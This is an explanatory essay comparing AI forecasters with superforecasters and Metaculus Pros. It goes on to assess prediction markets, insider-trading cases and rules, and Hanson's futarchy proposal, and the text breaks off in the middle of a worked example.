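In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system had since become the first AI to move ahead of the superforecasters' median on market questions.

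The institute tested each system against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption were true. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, all well above the usual threshold of 0.05. These results do not prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, especially since only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. The institute also warned that the confidence intervals overlap a lot, that more results could change the picture, and that the statistical link to 2024 gets weaker over time.

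Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the result, replied a week later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teams do better than individuals. An AI system that matched one superforecaster working alone would not necessarily match a team that debates a question for weeks.

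This is a strong objection to ForecastBench, but it doesn't show that a team would win. Showing that requires testing both sides at the same time, as Metaculus does. The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that if the design stays the same, the new round would only "reset the clock". Good Judgment would prefer an ongoing contest in which people can update their forecasts and public and private decision makers nominate the questions.

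A second objection concerns the questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment argues that these are really dataset questions, since anyone can work out a decent answer from sports or climate records, and that decision makers rarely ask anything like them. Alur and colleagues, who have no commercial interest in superforecasting, make a similar complaint about questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings.

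A harder test used 322 questions from heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology, each forecast on five different dates. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, where lower is better, so the AI was worse on the questions that matter most to governments, at least in 2025. But a blend that gave the market two-thirds of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone. A ministry could therefore gain from consulting an AI forecaster that is less accurate than its other sources.

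Some superforecasters raised another doubt when the institute surveyed them in early 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who pointed out that with enough entries, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. In July, though, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on early results from dataset questions. Luck is a less convincing explanation for 17 entries than for one, although they could have been lucky together because they answered many of the same questions.

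### Do the machines copy the market?

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. If an AI forecaster mostly repeats the market price, it would not help a ministry with a question that has no market.

Dominus tested whether entrants add anything to the market price by comparing the Brier scores of 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, with the market's score. With so many tests, a few entries would seem to beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were worse than the market and none was better.

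Only two came close to significance after the correction for multiple comparisons. Without it, Cassi's system beat the market with p = 0.004 and the superforecasters did so with p = 0.017. Dominus argues that these two results don't need the correction because other people had singled out both before the test. That seems right for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. But the institute singled out Cassi because it topped the same leaderboard, so luck may have played a part in the choice. The superforecasters' smaller edge is probably better evidence of skill.

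An entry that submitted the price it had seen would score about 70.9 on the 100-point scale, compared with 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters. ForecastBench runs its own plain models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. They score 51.5 without it, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is lower than if they had copied the price exactly.

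A system's forecasts can correlate highly with the market price without being copied from it, because a good forecaster and a good market ought to agree. About half of the market questions also have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for disagreement. The superforecasters could see the price too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

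The best evidence that an AI can forecast without seeing a market price comes from Alur and colleagues, who tested their system on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. The system scored 0.085 with the price hidden and the main betting sites blocked, compared with 0.096 for the price alone. When it could see the price, it scored 0.075. The set of questions is small, and the system did worse than the market on a harder test, but it was clearly doing more than copying the price.

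Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one decision is little evidence of greater skill. A 92% forecast would have scored 0.006 on the Brier scale, barely worse than the perfect score of 0, while a 100% forecast would have scored 1 if the Fed had not cut rates.

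Relying on market prices also raises a question of legitimacy. If a ministry relies on an AI forecaster that reads betting sites, anyone rich enough to move the price in a thinly traded market could influence the ministry's view without contacting it. The ministry could ask for each forecast with and without market prices, and publish both.

### Metaculus tests both sides at once

FutureEval avoids the frozen baseline, because the Pros and the bots answer the same questions in the same season. There were 99 questions in spring 2026. The Pros had three days per question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said. Metaculus chose the ten bots that scored best on a separate set of questions. For yes-or-no questions, it used the median forecast of those bots and the median forecast of the ten Pros.

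On a question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bots' probability and p is the Pros'. If the bots said 63% and the Pros 70%, the score is −10.5. Zero means that the two teams did equally well. The average can be converted back into how much less probability the bots gave to what actually happened, at least for questions with a few fixed answers:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Probability given to the actual outcome, relative to the Pros |
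|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons, then nearly disappeared within a year. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports p = 0.935 for the summer result, so if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the spring result, −4.87 to 2.37, allows a modest lead for either side but nothing close to the 2025 gap. Good Judgment wrote in July that the Pros led "by a large margin" in every season, which was a fair description of most of the earlier seasons, but Wilson did not publish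 the spring result until September.

Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The Pros also beat the bot team on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the totals were almost even. A ministry that mainly fears being badly wrong might therefore value the bots more than the final score suggests.

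An AI has also won the Metaculus Cup, which asks about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, people came first and second and an AI came third. On 20 August, a bot called laertes led the summer cup with 661 points, 40 more than the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time. De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that enter, compares such results to exhibition matches. A single win on fifty questions depends a good deal on luck. The FutureEval series is much better evidence because it has a longer record and fixed teams.

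### What it costs to count everyone

In summer 2026, Metaculus also combined the forecasts of all 274 bots, counting each bot equally. The full team scored −12.08 against the Pros, while the top ten scored −0.26. The full team typically gave about 11% less probability to what actually happened than the top ten did, for example 62% where the top ten gave 70%. It was about as far behind the Pros as the top ten had been in 2024.

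These results directly measure how much accuracy can be lost by giving every bot an equal say. In spring, the best bot alone scored about −4.5, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. A median of the whole field reflects the typical bot, and in spring more than a third of the field were Metaculus's own test bots, many of which ran older models with the same prompt.

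With software, the loss of accuracy does not make the forecast any fairer. The loss would probably be different for a panel of 274 citizens, who know different things and do not share a prompt. A ministry that wanted to give those citizens an equal say would need to measure the loss, and could do it in the same way, by scoring the full panel and the best ten on the same questions.

Metaculus offers a sensible compromise by letting anyone enter but counting only those who have done well on earlier questions. In spring, hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots, including two of the top three. The Good Judgment Project required a degree, so people without one could not enter. Someone whose bot fails to qualify on Metaculus has no say in the forecast, but she had the same chance as a large company and can try again next season.

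### People who forecast with AI help

A ministry might prefer to keep its human forecasters and give them an AI assistant. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant designed to give good advice. Others had one designed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. A control group used an older model that gave no numerical predictions. Both groups with the newer assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group.

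Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped almost as much as the good one. One odd question had a large effect on the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Even then, most of the benefit did not depend on the quality of the advice. Perhaps people gained from the assistant's general knowledge, or from having to talk a question through. Either way, an official whose forecasts improved after she got an assistant would have no reason to suspect it was flawed.

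The researchers also tested whether the assistants helped weaker forecasters more than strong ones, and whether they made the crowd's combined forecast worse by making people's answers too similar. The data did not consistently support either idea. With only six questions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also used models from early 2024, which were much weaker forecasters than today's.

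*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites work by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but their combined judgement worse. The jury theorem leads one to expect this when many people copy one adviser. Spiro notes that, unlike with older sources of shared opinion, many people consult an AI privately, so nobody can see how much of a panel's agreement comes from a single source. Asking panel members to record a forecast before they open the assistant would reveal this.

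Business experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the task. In a retail field experiment in the same paper, AI demand forecasts worked best on their own over short horizons in uncertain conditions, while people improved them over long horizons in stable conditions. In a bakery, AI help made forecasts of the next day's sales more accurate and cut waste, but total sales fell, possibly because the bakery baked more cautiously and ran out more often. A ministry could likewise run short of vaccines if it judged its forecasters only by how many doses went unused.

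### What the contests have not tested

Both contests favour questions that resolve soon. Questions in the spring tournament on Metaculus resolved between January and May, within a few months of the forecasts, but a ministry that must order vaccine in spring needs forecasts for the following winter. Good Judgment argues that the ForecastBench questions that have resolved are mostly short-term and rich in data, which suits AI. De Neufville used to think judgement gave people an advantage, but now thinks it matters less. He argues that people often fall back on judgement because they have no time for a full analysis, whereas an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Neither side can settle this disagreement until more long-range questions resolve.

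A language model may sometimes be the wrong tool. Xu and colleagues find that the evidence does not show that language models extrapolate numerical series better than specialised statistical models. In one study they cite, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. To forecast next week's hospital admissions, the ministry may do as well with a conventional model that costs far less to run. A language model would be more useful when important information has appeared in news reports but not yet in the admissions data.

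The contests are even weaker evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. One ForecastBench question asked whether an infrastructure disaster costing over a billion dollars would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Since no such disaster happened, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% would both have earned almost perfect Brier scores, only 0.0001 apart, even though the first is a hundred times higher. Most winning bots also set a minimum probability for their forecasts, so they can't express very small risks. The parity result therefore adds little credibility to the automated dashboard of catastrophic risks.

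Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record, at least in the case these contests make easy to check. In the institute's survey of early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI systems had matched the benchmark by July 2026. The superforecasters were closest, and many of them thought the milestone would not mean much, but even they seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. AI forecasters might do better on such questions, but FutureEval and ForecastBench are too new to have scored anyone's forecasts of AI several years ahead.

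Governments also need to know what a policy would do, a conditional question that is harder to score. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tests how well AI predicts the results of economic studies and concludes that the forecasts can usefully inform policy. It argues that a randomised trial would be better, but that decision makers often have none, so the AI only has to improve on human guesses. This standard is reasonable for a ministry that would otherwise guess, but less so if the forecast became an excuse not to run the trial.

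De Neufville thinks the probability of a single outcome is seldom enough for a decision maker, who also needs to know why something is likely and what would change it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows how a public body could provide this. It publishes the forecasts of three AI companies beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and readers can search the AI systems' reasoning and see which questions have since resolved. Critics could then dispute the reasoning as well as the number. But Xu and colleagues warn that an agent can write coherent reasoning that does not support its conclusion, and nobody can check the conclusion against the facts until the event. A ministry that published such reasoning would therefore need an official to read it and judge whether the number follows from it.

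## Prediction markets and the dispute over insider trading

None of the 527 ForecastBench entries that Dominus tested clearly beat the prices on betting sites, so a ministry might skip the AI forecaster and use those prices instead. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The two largest are Kalshi, which is overseen by the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and Polymarket, whose international site is not registered with the CFTC. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, put trading on CFTC-registered exchanges at more than $25 billion in 2025. These markets have an unusual legitimacy problem, because someone who betrays a secret by trading on it may also improve the forecast.

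### How a price becomes a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on a large influenza outbreak this winter trades at 30 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 30% expects to break even whether she buys or sells, so the price is roughly the market's probability.

Suppose a virologist sees new data and thinks the chance of an outbreak is 45%. She buys 1,000 contracts from several sellers, at prices that climb from 30 to 40 cents as the cheaper offers run out, and pays $350 in total. On her estimate the contracts are worth $450, so she expects to make $100, but she will lose all $350 if there is no outbreak. The ministry now sees a price of 40 cents, even though she has published nothing.

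If a vaccine maker then pushes the price to 60 cents to frighten the ministry, the virologist can profit by betting against an outbreak. A contract that pays $1 if there is no outbreak now costs about 40 cents, and she thinks it is worth 55. In effect, the manipulator pays her to correct the price. Macey and Enriques report that attempts to manipulate political betting markets have generally moved prices only briefly, and that in experiments informed traders often earned more when a manipulator took part.

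The correction depends on informed people being willing to trade. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites an experiment on Manifold, a play-money site, in which randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks. The effect was larger in markets with fewer traders. A contract on one district's hospital admissions might attract only a handful of people, so a ministry should trust its price much less than that of a contract on a presidential election.

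Prices also tend to overstate the probability of unlikely events. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, whose study Macey and Enriques summarise, examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that cheap ones paid out substantially less often than their prices implied. A 5-cent price for a contract on a rare disaster such as a pandemic therefore probably overstates the risk.

A trader's profit also doesn't always measure her skill as a forecaster. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, note that the classical theory equates accuracy with profit only for one kind of automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a quoted price. The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known version. A trader who moves its price from p to q receives b × ln(q/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where b sets how much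 money it takes to move the price. With b at $100, moving the price from 30% to 45% earns about $41 if there is an outbreak and loses about $24 if there isn't. This is a proper scoring rule, so the virologist does best by moving the price all the way to 45%. Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers instead, so a trader's profit there also depends on the prices that other people will accept.

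Even so, prediction markets have forecast well. Gomez-Cram reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that Polymarket prices the day before companies announced earnings pointed to the right outcome 78% of the time, compared with 62% for analysts. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi's prices predicted the national race between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris more accurately than every poll-based forecaster. That is much weaker evidence because it concerns a single election. Polymarket gave Trump only about a 55% chance on the eve of the vote.

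### The 3% who make the prices accurate

In *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), the finance researchers Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung credit this accuracy to a small minority of traders. People often credit the wisdom of crowds instead. According to the Jerusalem Post, the researchers studied about $13.76 billion of Polymarket trading from 1.72 million accounts between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of the accounts, roughly 54,000, were consistently profitable, and their trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes.

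The skilled minority of traders mostly used public information. They reacted faster to news, spotted related contracts whose prices were inconsistent, and bet against the crowd's habitual mistakes. Each traded in 78 markets on average, which is hard to explain by inside knowledge. The crowd supplied about 70% of the volume and almost none of the information, and its losses paid for the skilled traders' profits.

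The researchers also looked for insiders by searching for accounts with suspicious timing, a willingness to buy at almost any price, and implausibly good records in markets prone to leaks. They flagged 967 accounts, with about 0.2% of trading volume and 1.3% of profits, in 6% of markets. That is probably an undercount, because a method based on track records can easily miss someone who knows one secret and bets once, as the legal scholars Mitts and Ofir point out in criticism reported by Macey and Enriques. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, prediction markets would be nearly as accurate without insiders.

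The 3% resemble the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, who were the top 2% of its volunteers. The project weighted people by their scores, but a market also weights them by their money. A nurse who notices an outbreak early and can spare $50 will move the price much less than a trading firm that has read about it. *Prediction Laundering* (2026) argues that a price can therefore reflect the strategic moves of a few dominant traders instead of a collective belief.

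Traders don't represent the public, which is a fair objection to calling the price the voice of the public, but it doesn't show that the price is wrong. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* estimated traders' politics from the 2024 vote in their home zip codes. Among casual traders, the two parties' supporters differed by about seven percentage points in the direction of their bets. Among people with more than 100 trades, who set the prices, the gap was zero. Trading profit was also unrelated to sex. An unrepresentative group of traders can apparently produce an unbiased price, provided enough of them care more about winning money than about supporting their side.

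### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, was preparing to open its own prediction market, the Policy Analysis Market. Hanson helped design it. Traders would have bet small sums on the economic health, political stability and military activity of eight Middle Eastern countries, and on how US policy would affect them. The project's website also showed sample contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of Jordan's king and a North Korean missile attack.

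On 28 July, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project at a press conference. Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, before anyone had made a trade.

Most of the outrage was about decency, since the senators found it grotesque for a government to invite people to profit from a murder. Critics also raised objections about incentives and accuracy, arguing that terrorists could bet on their own attacks or place false bets to mislead the Pentagon. Small stakes would have largely answered these objections, because nobody could have financed an attack with the winnings. But the Pentagon did not try to answer them, even though a small trial could have shown whether the forecasts were any good.

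The intelligence agencies' internal market, where analysts bet only points, opened seven years later and ran for a decade without a comparable scandal. This suggests that the senators objected mainly to public gambling on deaths rather than to officials assigning probabilities to them.

### The bets on Maduro's capture

In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Polymarket had offered a contract on whether he would be out of power by 31 January. In April, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces master sergeant, with using classified information to bet on that contract. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that Van Dyke helped plan and carry out the operation from 8 December 2025, had signed nondisclosure agreements covering it, and made more than $400,000 by betting about $33,000.

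The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* lists five charges against Van Dyke: stealing secret government information, using it for his own profit, commodities fraud, wire fraud, and making an illegal financial transaction. He pleaded not guilty. Cohen (2026) reported on 7 December, in *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*, that the trial was due to begin that day.

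Mitts and Ofir estimate that suspicious trades on the contract made a profit of about $485,000 on $38,500 staked, somewhat more than prosecutors allege. The average purchase price was 7.4 cents, which implies about 520,000 contracts. These purchases apparently had little effect on the price, so a reader of Polymarket would still have thought Maduro very likely to stay, and the public learned almost nothing from the leak. A jump to 60 cents would have made the forecast far better, but Maduro's guards could have seen it too.

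### Hanson's case for insiders

Hanson wants insiders to trade because people who know the answer make the price more accurate. "The purpose of the market is to inform decisions," he told Roytburg (2026) in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*. He thinks that if insiders stay away, the market loses much of its advantage over polls and newspapers.

Hanson compares traders to journalists' sources. Organisations may use contracts to protect their secrets, but society also accepts that reporters will try to uncover them. He argues that any law forbidding government employees to trade on prediction markets should, by the same logic, forbid them to talk to reporters. He also considers it elitist to reserve important information for a select few.

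The law professors Macey and Enriques support much of this argument. An insider who trades a company's shares may take something valuable from the company and raise its cost of capital. But a prediction market doesn't finance anyone, and in their view the only useful thing it produces is the price. They give the example of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, when one candidate's price rose from about 2 cents to over 70 in the hours before the announcement. They think the market worked as it should, and that any fault lay in how the Norwegian institution protected its secrets.

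But the Nobel leak brought the news forward by only a few hours. Roytburg's other examples are similar. Traders revealed Lady Gaga's surprise appearance at the Super Bowl a day early, and an anonymous trader made about $300,000 by correctly betting on four pardons in the final hours of Joe Biden's presidency. A ministry that orders vaccine in spring gains nothing from getting news a day early in January. Insiders are most valuable when they know something months ahead, and few people have such knowledge about an epidemic.

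Hanson's comparison with journalism is also a weaker defence for a soldier than it might seem, because a soldier may not give classified plans to a reporter either. Hanson doesn't dispute that betting on a mission before it begins is an operational risk, and he accepts that organisations can enforce promises of secrecy. So he and the prosecutors may mostly agree about a case like Van Dyke's. They would disagree more about a campaign worker who bets on an unpublished poll, or about any rule that covers people who never promised to keep a secret.

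### Fairness and secrecy

The fairness objection is that ordinary traders lose to people who already know the answer. One trader's gain on such a contract is another's loss, so if the allegations are true, whoever took the other side of the Maduro bets lost $400,000. Hanson replies with the poker player's rule that if you can't see the fool at the table, you should leave, because you are the fool. Macey and Enriques add that nearly every trade involves someone who knows more than the other side, and that a rule requiring equal information would punish people who do research along with those who steal information. They favor warning traders about the kind of market they are entering.

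This answer is reasonable for adults who treat the market as a game. It is less comfortable for a public forecasting institution, because its accuracy would depend on a steady supply of people who haven't understood the warning. A ministry that relied on the market price would benefit from their losses without paying for its forecasts.

The secrecy objection applies even when prices are accurate. A price that correctly forecasts a raid endangers the people who carry it out, and a better forecast puts them in more danger. For military operations, it seems right to give up the forecast. Secrecy is harder to defend for something like a ministry's unpublished estimate of hospital deaths, which the public has an interest in knowing. But the ministry could publish that estimate itself, and then no market would be needed to reveal it.

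Rules made for decency's sake can make a market's prices less useful as forecasts. After Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was killed, Kalshi refused to pay traders who had bet that he would leave office, because its rules did not count death. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*, describes the dispute that followed. Under that rule, the price reflected only the chance that he would leave office alive. Anyone who used it to estimate the chance of a change of leader would have guessed too low, and for a man in his eighties the difference could be large.

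### When insiders make forecasts worse

Two further objections concern accuracy. The first is that insiders drive other traders away. Suppose a dealer always offers to buy and sell the outbreak contract, whose fair price is 30 cents. If one trader in ten secretly knows the result and the rest buy or sell at random, the dealer breaks even only by selling at about 34 cents and buying at about 26, because a buyer may know that the outbreak is coming and a seller may know that it isn't. An honest analyst who thinks the contract is worth 33 cents then has no reason to trade. If only one trader in a hundred knows the result, the dealer needs a gap of less than a cent between the two prices.

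Suspected insiders account for so little of the trading on Polymarket that this harm is probably small. But if the crowd got tired of losing and left the site, the skilled 3% would lose their income, and prices would become less accurate on questions to which nobody knows the answer, such as those about next winter's influenza. Insiders can make up for the lost accuracy where they exist, but a ministry most needs forecasts on the questions that have no insiders.

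The other objection is that people who can influence an event may bet on it. Suppose an official who decides on school closures buys 50,000 contracts at 60 cents each that pay out if schools stay open until March. She now stands to gain $20,000 by delaying a closure. Because the market favoured open schools, the delay would make it look accurate and improve its Brier score while harming the children. If market prices determined policy, as under futarchy, a trader could try to influence policy without holding any office.

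An official who has placed a bet also has a reason to withhold what she knows from her colleagues until she has finished buying. Macey and Enriques describe the same temptation among company managers, who may delay announcements while they build up positions. The official's trades might make the public price slightly more accurate, but the ministry's own forecast would get worse.

Macey and Enriques, however, would have exchanges refuse to list any contract whose outcome particular people can control, much as the law bars people from insuring a stranger's life. They mention a chief executive who, during a call with investors, read aloud the whole list of words that people had bet on him using. Their rule seems well suited to public forecasting because it would exclude contracts on whether the ministry closes schools but allow contracts on whether there is an outbreak, which is what the ministry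 needs to know. Whoever counts the cases that settle an outbreak contract should still be barred from betting.

### The rules so far

The CFTC polices insider trading mainly through its Rule 180.1, which prohibits trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever owns it. The rule doesn't require traders to have equal information. In February 2026 the agency warned that two traders whom an exchange had disciplined might have broken it. The case against Van Dyke was the CFTC's first over insider trading in event contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). In May the agency and federal prosecutors brought actions against a Google engineer who allegedly made about $1.2 million by betting on the company's unpublished search rankings.

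Early in 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket changed their rules to bar candidates from trading on their own races, athletes on their own leagues and employees on contracts tied to their employers. In April, Kalshi fined and suspended three candidates for federal office who had bet on themselves. In November, it paused trading on what President Trump would say in public, after concerns about insider trading.

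Congress has proposed a lot and enacted little. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress* (2026) lists more than two dozen measures. These are the most relevant ones, with their latest reported status:

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Resolution 708 | Bans senators, Senate officers and Senate staff from trading event contracts | Adopted on 30 April 2026 |
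| Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act, House version | Bans federal officials and staff from betting on government matters if they have, or could get through their work, relevant secret information | Not passed by 20 November |
| Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act, Senate version | Forbids officials, including the president, to profit from secret information gained through their work | Not passed by 20 November |
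| DEATH BETS Act | Stops CFTC-registered exchanges offering contracts on war, terrorism, assassination or a person's death | Passed the Senate on 19 November; the House had yet to vote |
| Clause in the House defence bill | Requires the Pentagon to ban service members and civilian staff from trading when they have relevant secret information | Passed the House by August |
| CFTC rule on event contracts | Makes misuse of secret information a factor in deciding whether to prohibit a contract | Proposed in June; not final in August |

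Senate Resolution 708 is strict but narrow. Senators and their staff had to sell their contracts immediately, but their spouses and children may still trade and only have to disclose it. The resolution doesn't apply to the House, the White House or the armed forces. Under the Senate version of the Public Integrity Act, an official who broke the law would pay double the profit or $500, whichever was greater, so one who bet on a secret and lost would owe only $500.

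The Congressional Research Service compares a complete trading ban with a ban on using secret information. The complete ban is easy to understand but also stops people who have no special knowledge. The narrower ban is better targeted, but officials may find it hard to tell what counts as secret, and it may duplicate the CFTC's rule. The narrower ban is better for accuracy because it excludes fewer honest forecasts, while the complete ban is better for public trust because nobody has to prove what a senator knew. In Roll Call's *House panel advances partial prediction market ban* (2026), a committee chairman described his bill as a matter of "restoring public trust". Because Congress has only 535 members, banning all of them would reduce the markets' accuracy very little.

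Enforcement is harder, partly because the DEATH BETS Act applies only to exchanges registered with the CFTC, which leaves out Polymarket's international site. Polymarket says it blocks US users from that site, but the economist Harry Crane estimated that they account for 30% of its volume. A lobbying group formed by the CFTC-regulated exchanges, which have an interest in a high figure, paid for the estimate. Public trading records help investigators because they can show a new account making a large bet days before a surprise. But they don't show who owns the account or whether the owner had promised to keep the information secret. *US lawmakers introduce bill to crack down on insider trading* (Bulusu, 2026) describes a bill from two House Democrats that would encourage whistleblowers to supply this missing information.

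### Automated traders and everyone else

Ordinary traders lose far more to fast trading software than to insiders such as soldiers trading on secret information. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a study of 222 million trades that splits each trader's return into two parts, one from picking the right side and one from getting a good price. Retail traders lost money even though they picked the winning side more than half the time, while automated traders picked it about half the time and made hundreds of millions of dollars in profit.

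Someone who pays 55 cents for contracts that win 52% of the time is usually right but loses an average of 3 cents on each. A program that buys at 48 cents and sells at 52 earns 4 cents each time for always being ready to trade, without needing any information about influenza. A profitable account therefore need not be a good forecaster, which slightly complicates the finding that 3% of traders supply the accuracy. Both can be true, because the 3% study also tested whether its traders' bets predicted what happened.

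There is much less evidence about AI forecasters that trade on their own predictions. They probably make prices respond faster to public news. If a health agency reports a cluster of cases, an AI can read the report and buy within seconds from people who haven't yet withdrawn their old offers. A retiree who had offered to sell at 30 cents loses as much to the AI as she would have to an official with advance notice, but insider trading rules don't protect her from the AI.

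AI traders might also make prices less independent, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Unlike a committee of models with equal votes, a market at least rewards a person who spots such a mistake and bets against it. But that person needs enough money to move the price and the patience to wait for the result.

A ministry that wants accurate prices without relying on gamblers' losses could run Hanson's automated market maker on its own question and cover the losses itself. If the market maker's liquidity parameter, b, is $50,000 and the price starts at 50%, the most the ministry can lose is b × ln 2, or about $34,700. Traders as a group make money whenever the final price is closer to the actual outcome than the starting price was, so informed traders can profit without uninformed traders losing money. The ministry would still have to exclude the officials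 who decide on closures and the people who count the cases, and check that nobody was trading on their behalf.

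## Futarchy: letting conditional forecasts choose policy

Futarchy is a form of government in which markets forecast results with and without each proposed policy, and a policy becomes law if the forecast with it is clearly better. The forecasts compare the two cases because a market on an influenza outbreak alone would not show a ministry whether closing schools would do any good. Robin Hanson, the economist who helped design the Policy Analysis Market, proposed futarchy in 2000. It is probably the most ambitious plan for making forecasts binding, so that they settle decisions by rule instead of informing the people who decide.

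### How the proposal works

In the 2007 version of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson assumes that democracies fail mainly because they don't use information that somebody has, that speculative markets are the best way we know to gather information, and that anyone can tell afterwards whether a nation has prospered. He cites a study in which betting markets beat major national polls 451 times out of 596 in US presidential elections. This supports the assumption about markets but does not show that bad policies come from ignorance, since powerful groups may knowingly support them.

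In *Futarchy*, a short statement on his university page, Hanson argues against handing power to experts, as an epistocracy would, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. In a market, people who turn out to know little lose their money and with it their influence.

Suppose someone proposes a law that closes schools in severe outbreaks. The process would go like this:

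1. Elected representatives have already defined a measure of national welfare, W, on a scale from 0 to 1. It might start from gross domestic product (GDP) and add health, leisure or the environment.
2. Two markets open, and in both the contract pays W dollars once official agencies have measured W.
3. In one market, the exchange cancels every trade and returns the money unless the law passes. In the other, it does so unless the law fails.
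4. If the price in the "passes" market is clearly higher, the law takes effect.

Suppose the contract costs 52 cents in the "passes" market and 50 cents in the "fails" market. A trader who pays 52 cents gets her money back if the law fails. If it passes and the welfare measure W is 0.55, she makes 3 cents. Because of the refund, she only has to consider what happens if the law passes, so the price is a conditional forecast of welfare.

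Hanson suggests cautious settings. A proposer might pay $100,000 and get back ten times that from the government if the policy passed. The gap between the two prices would have to be at least twice each market's bid-ask spread (the difference between the best offers to buy and to sell), on average, in each of two consecutive weeks. With spreads of half a cent, the two-cent gap for the school law would be enough. The law could also be vetoed if prices in another market forecast a loss of welfare, using the definition of welfare that representatives will adopt a year later. Someone who noticed that the current measure ignored children's loneliness could bet that the representatives would soon add it.

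Hanson presents this as an engineer's sketch to test on a small scale. In the first version of the paper, from 2000, he set out four steps: using markets to estimate plain facts, then to estimate the effects of decisions, then to control one agency, and finally to control a government.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong. Parliament passes a spending bill with probability 0.9 if the economy is weak and 0.1 if it is strong. The bill has no effect on the chance of a recession, which is 0.6 if the economy is weak and 0.2 if it is strong.

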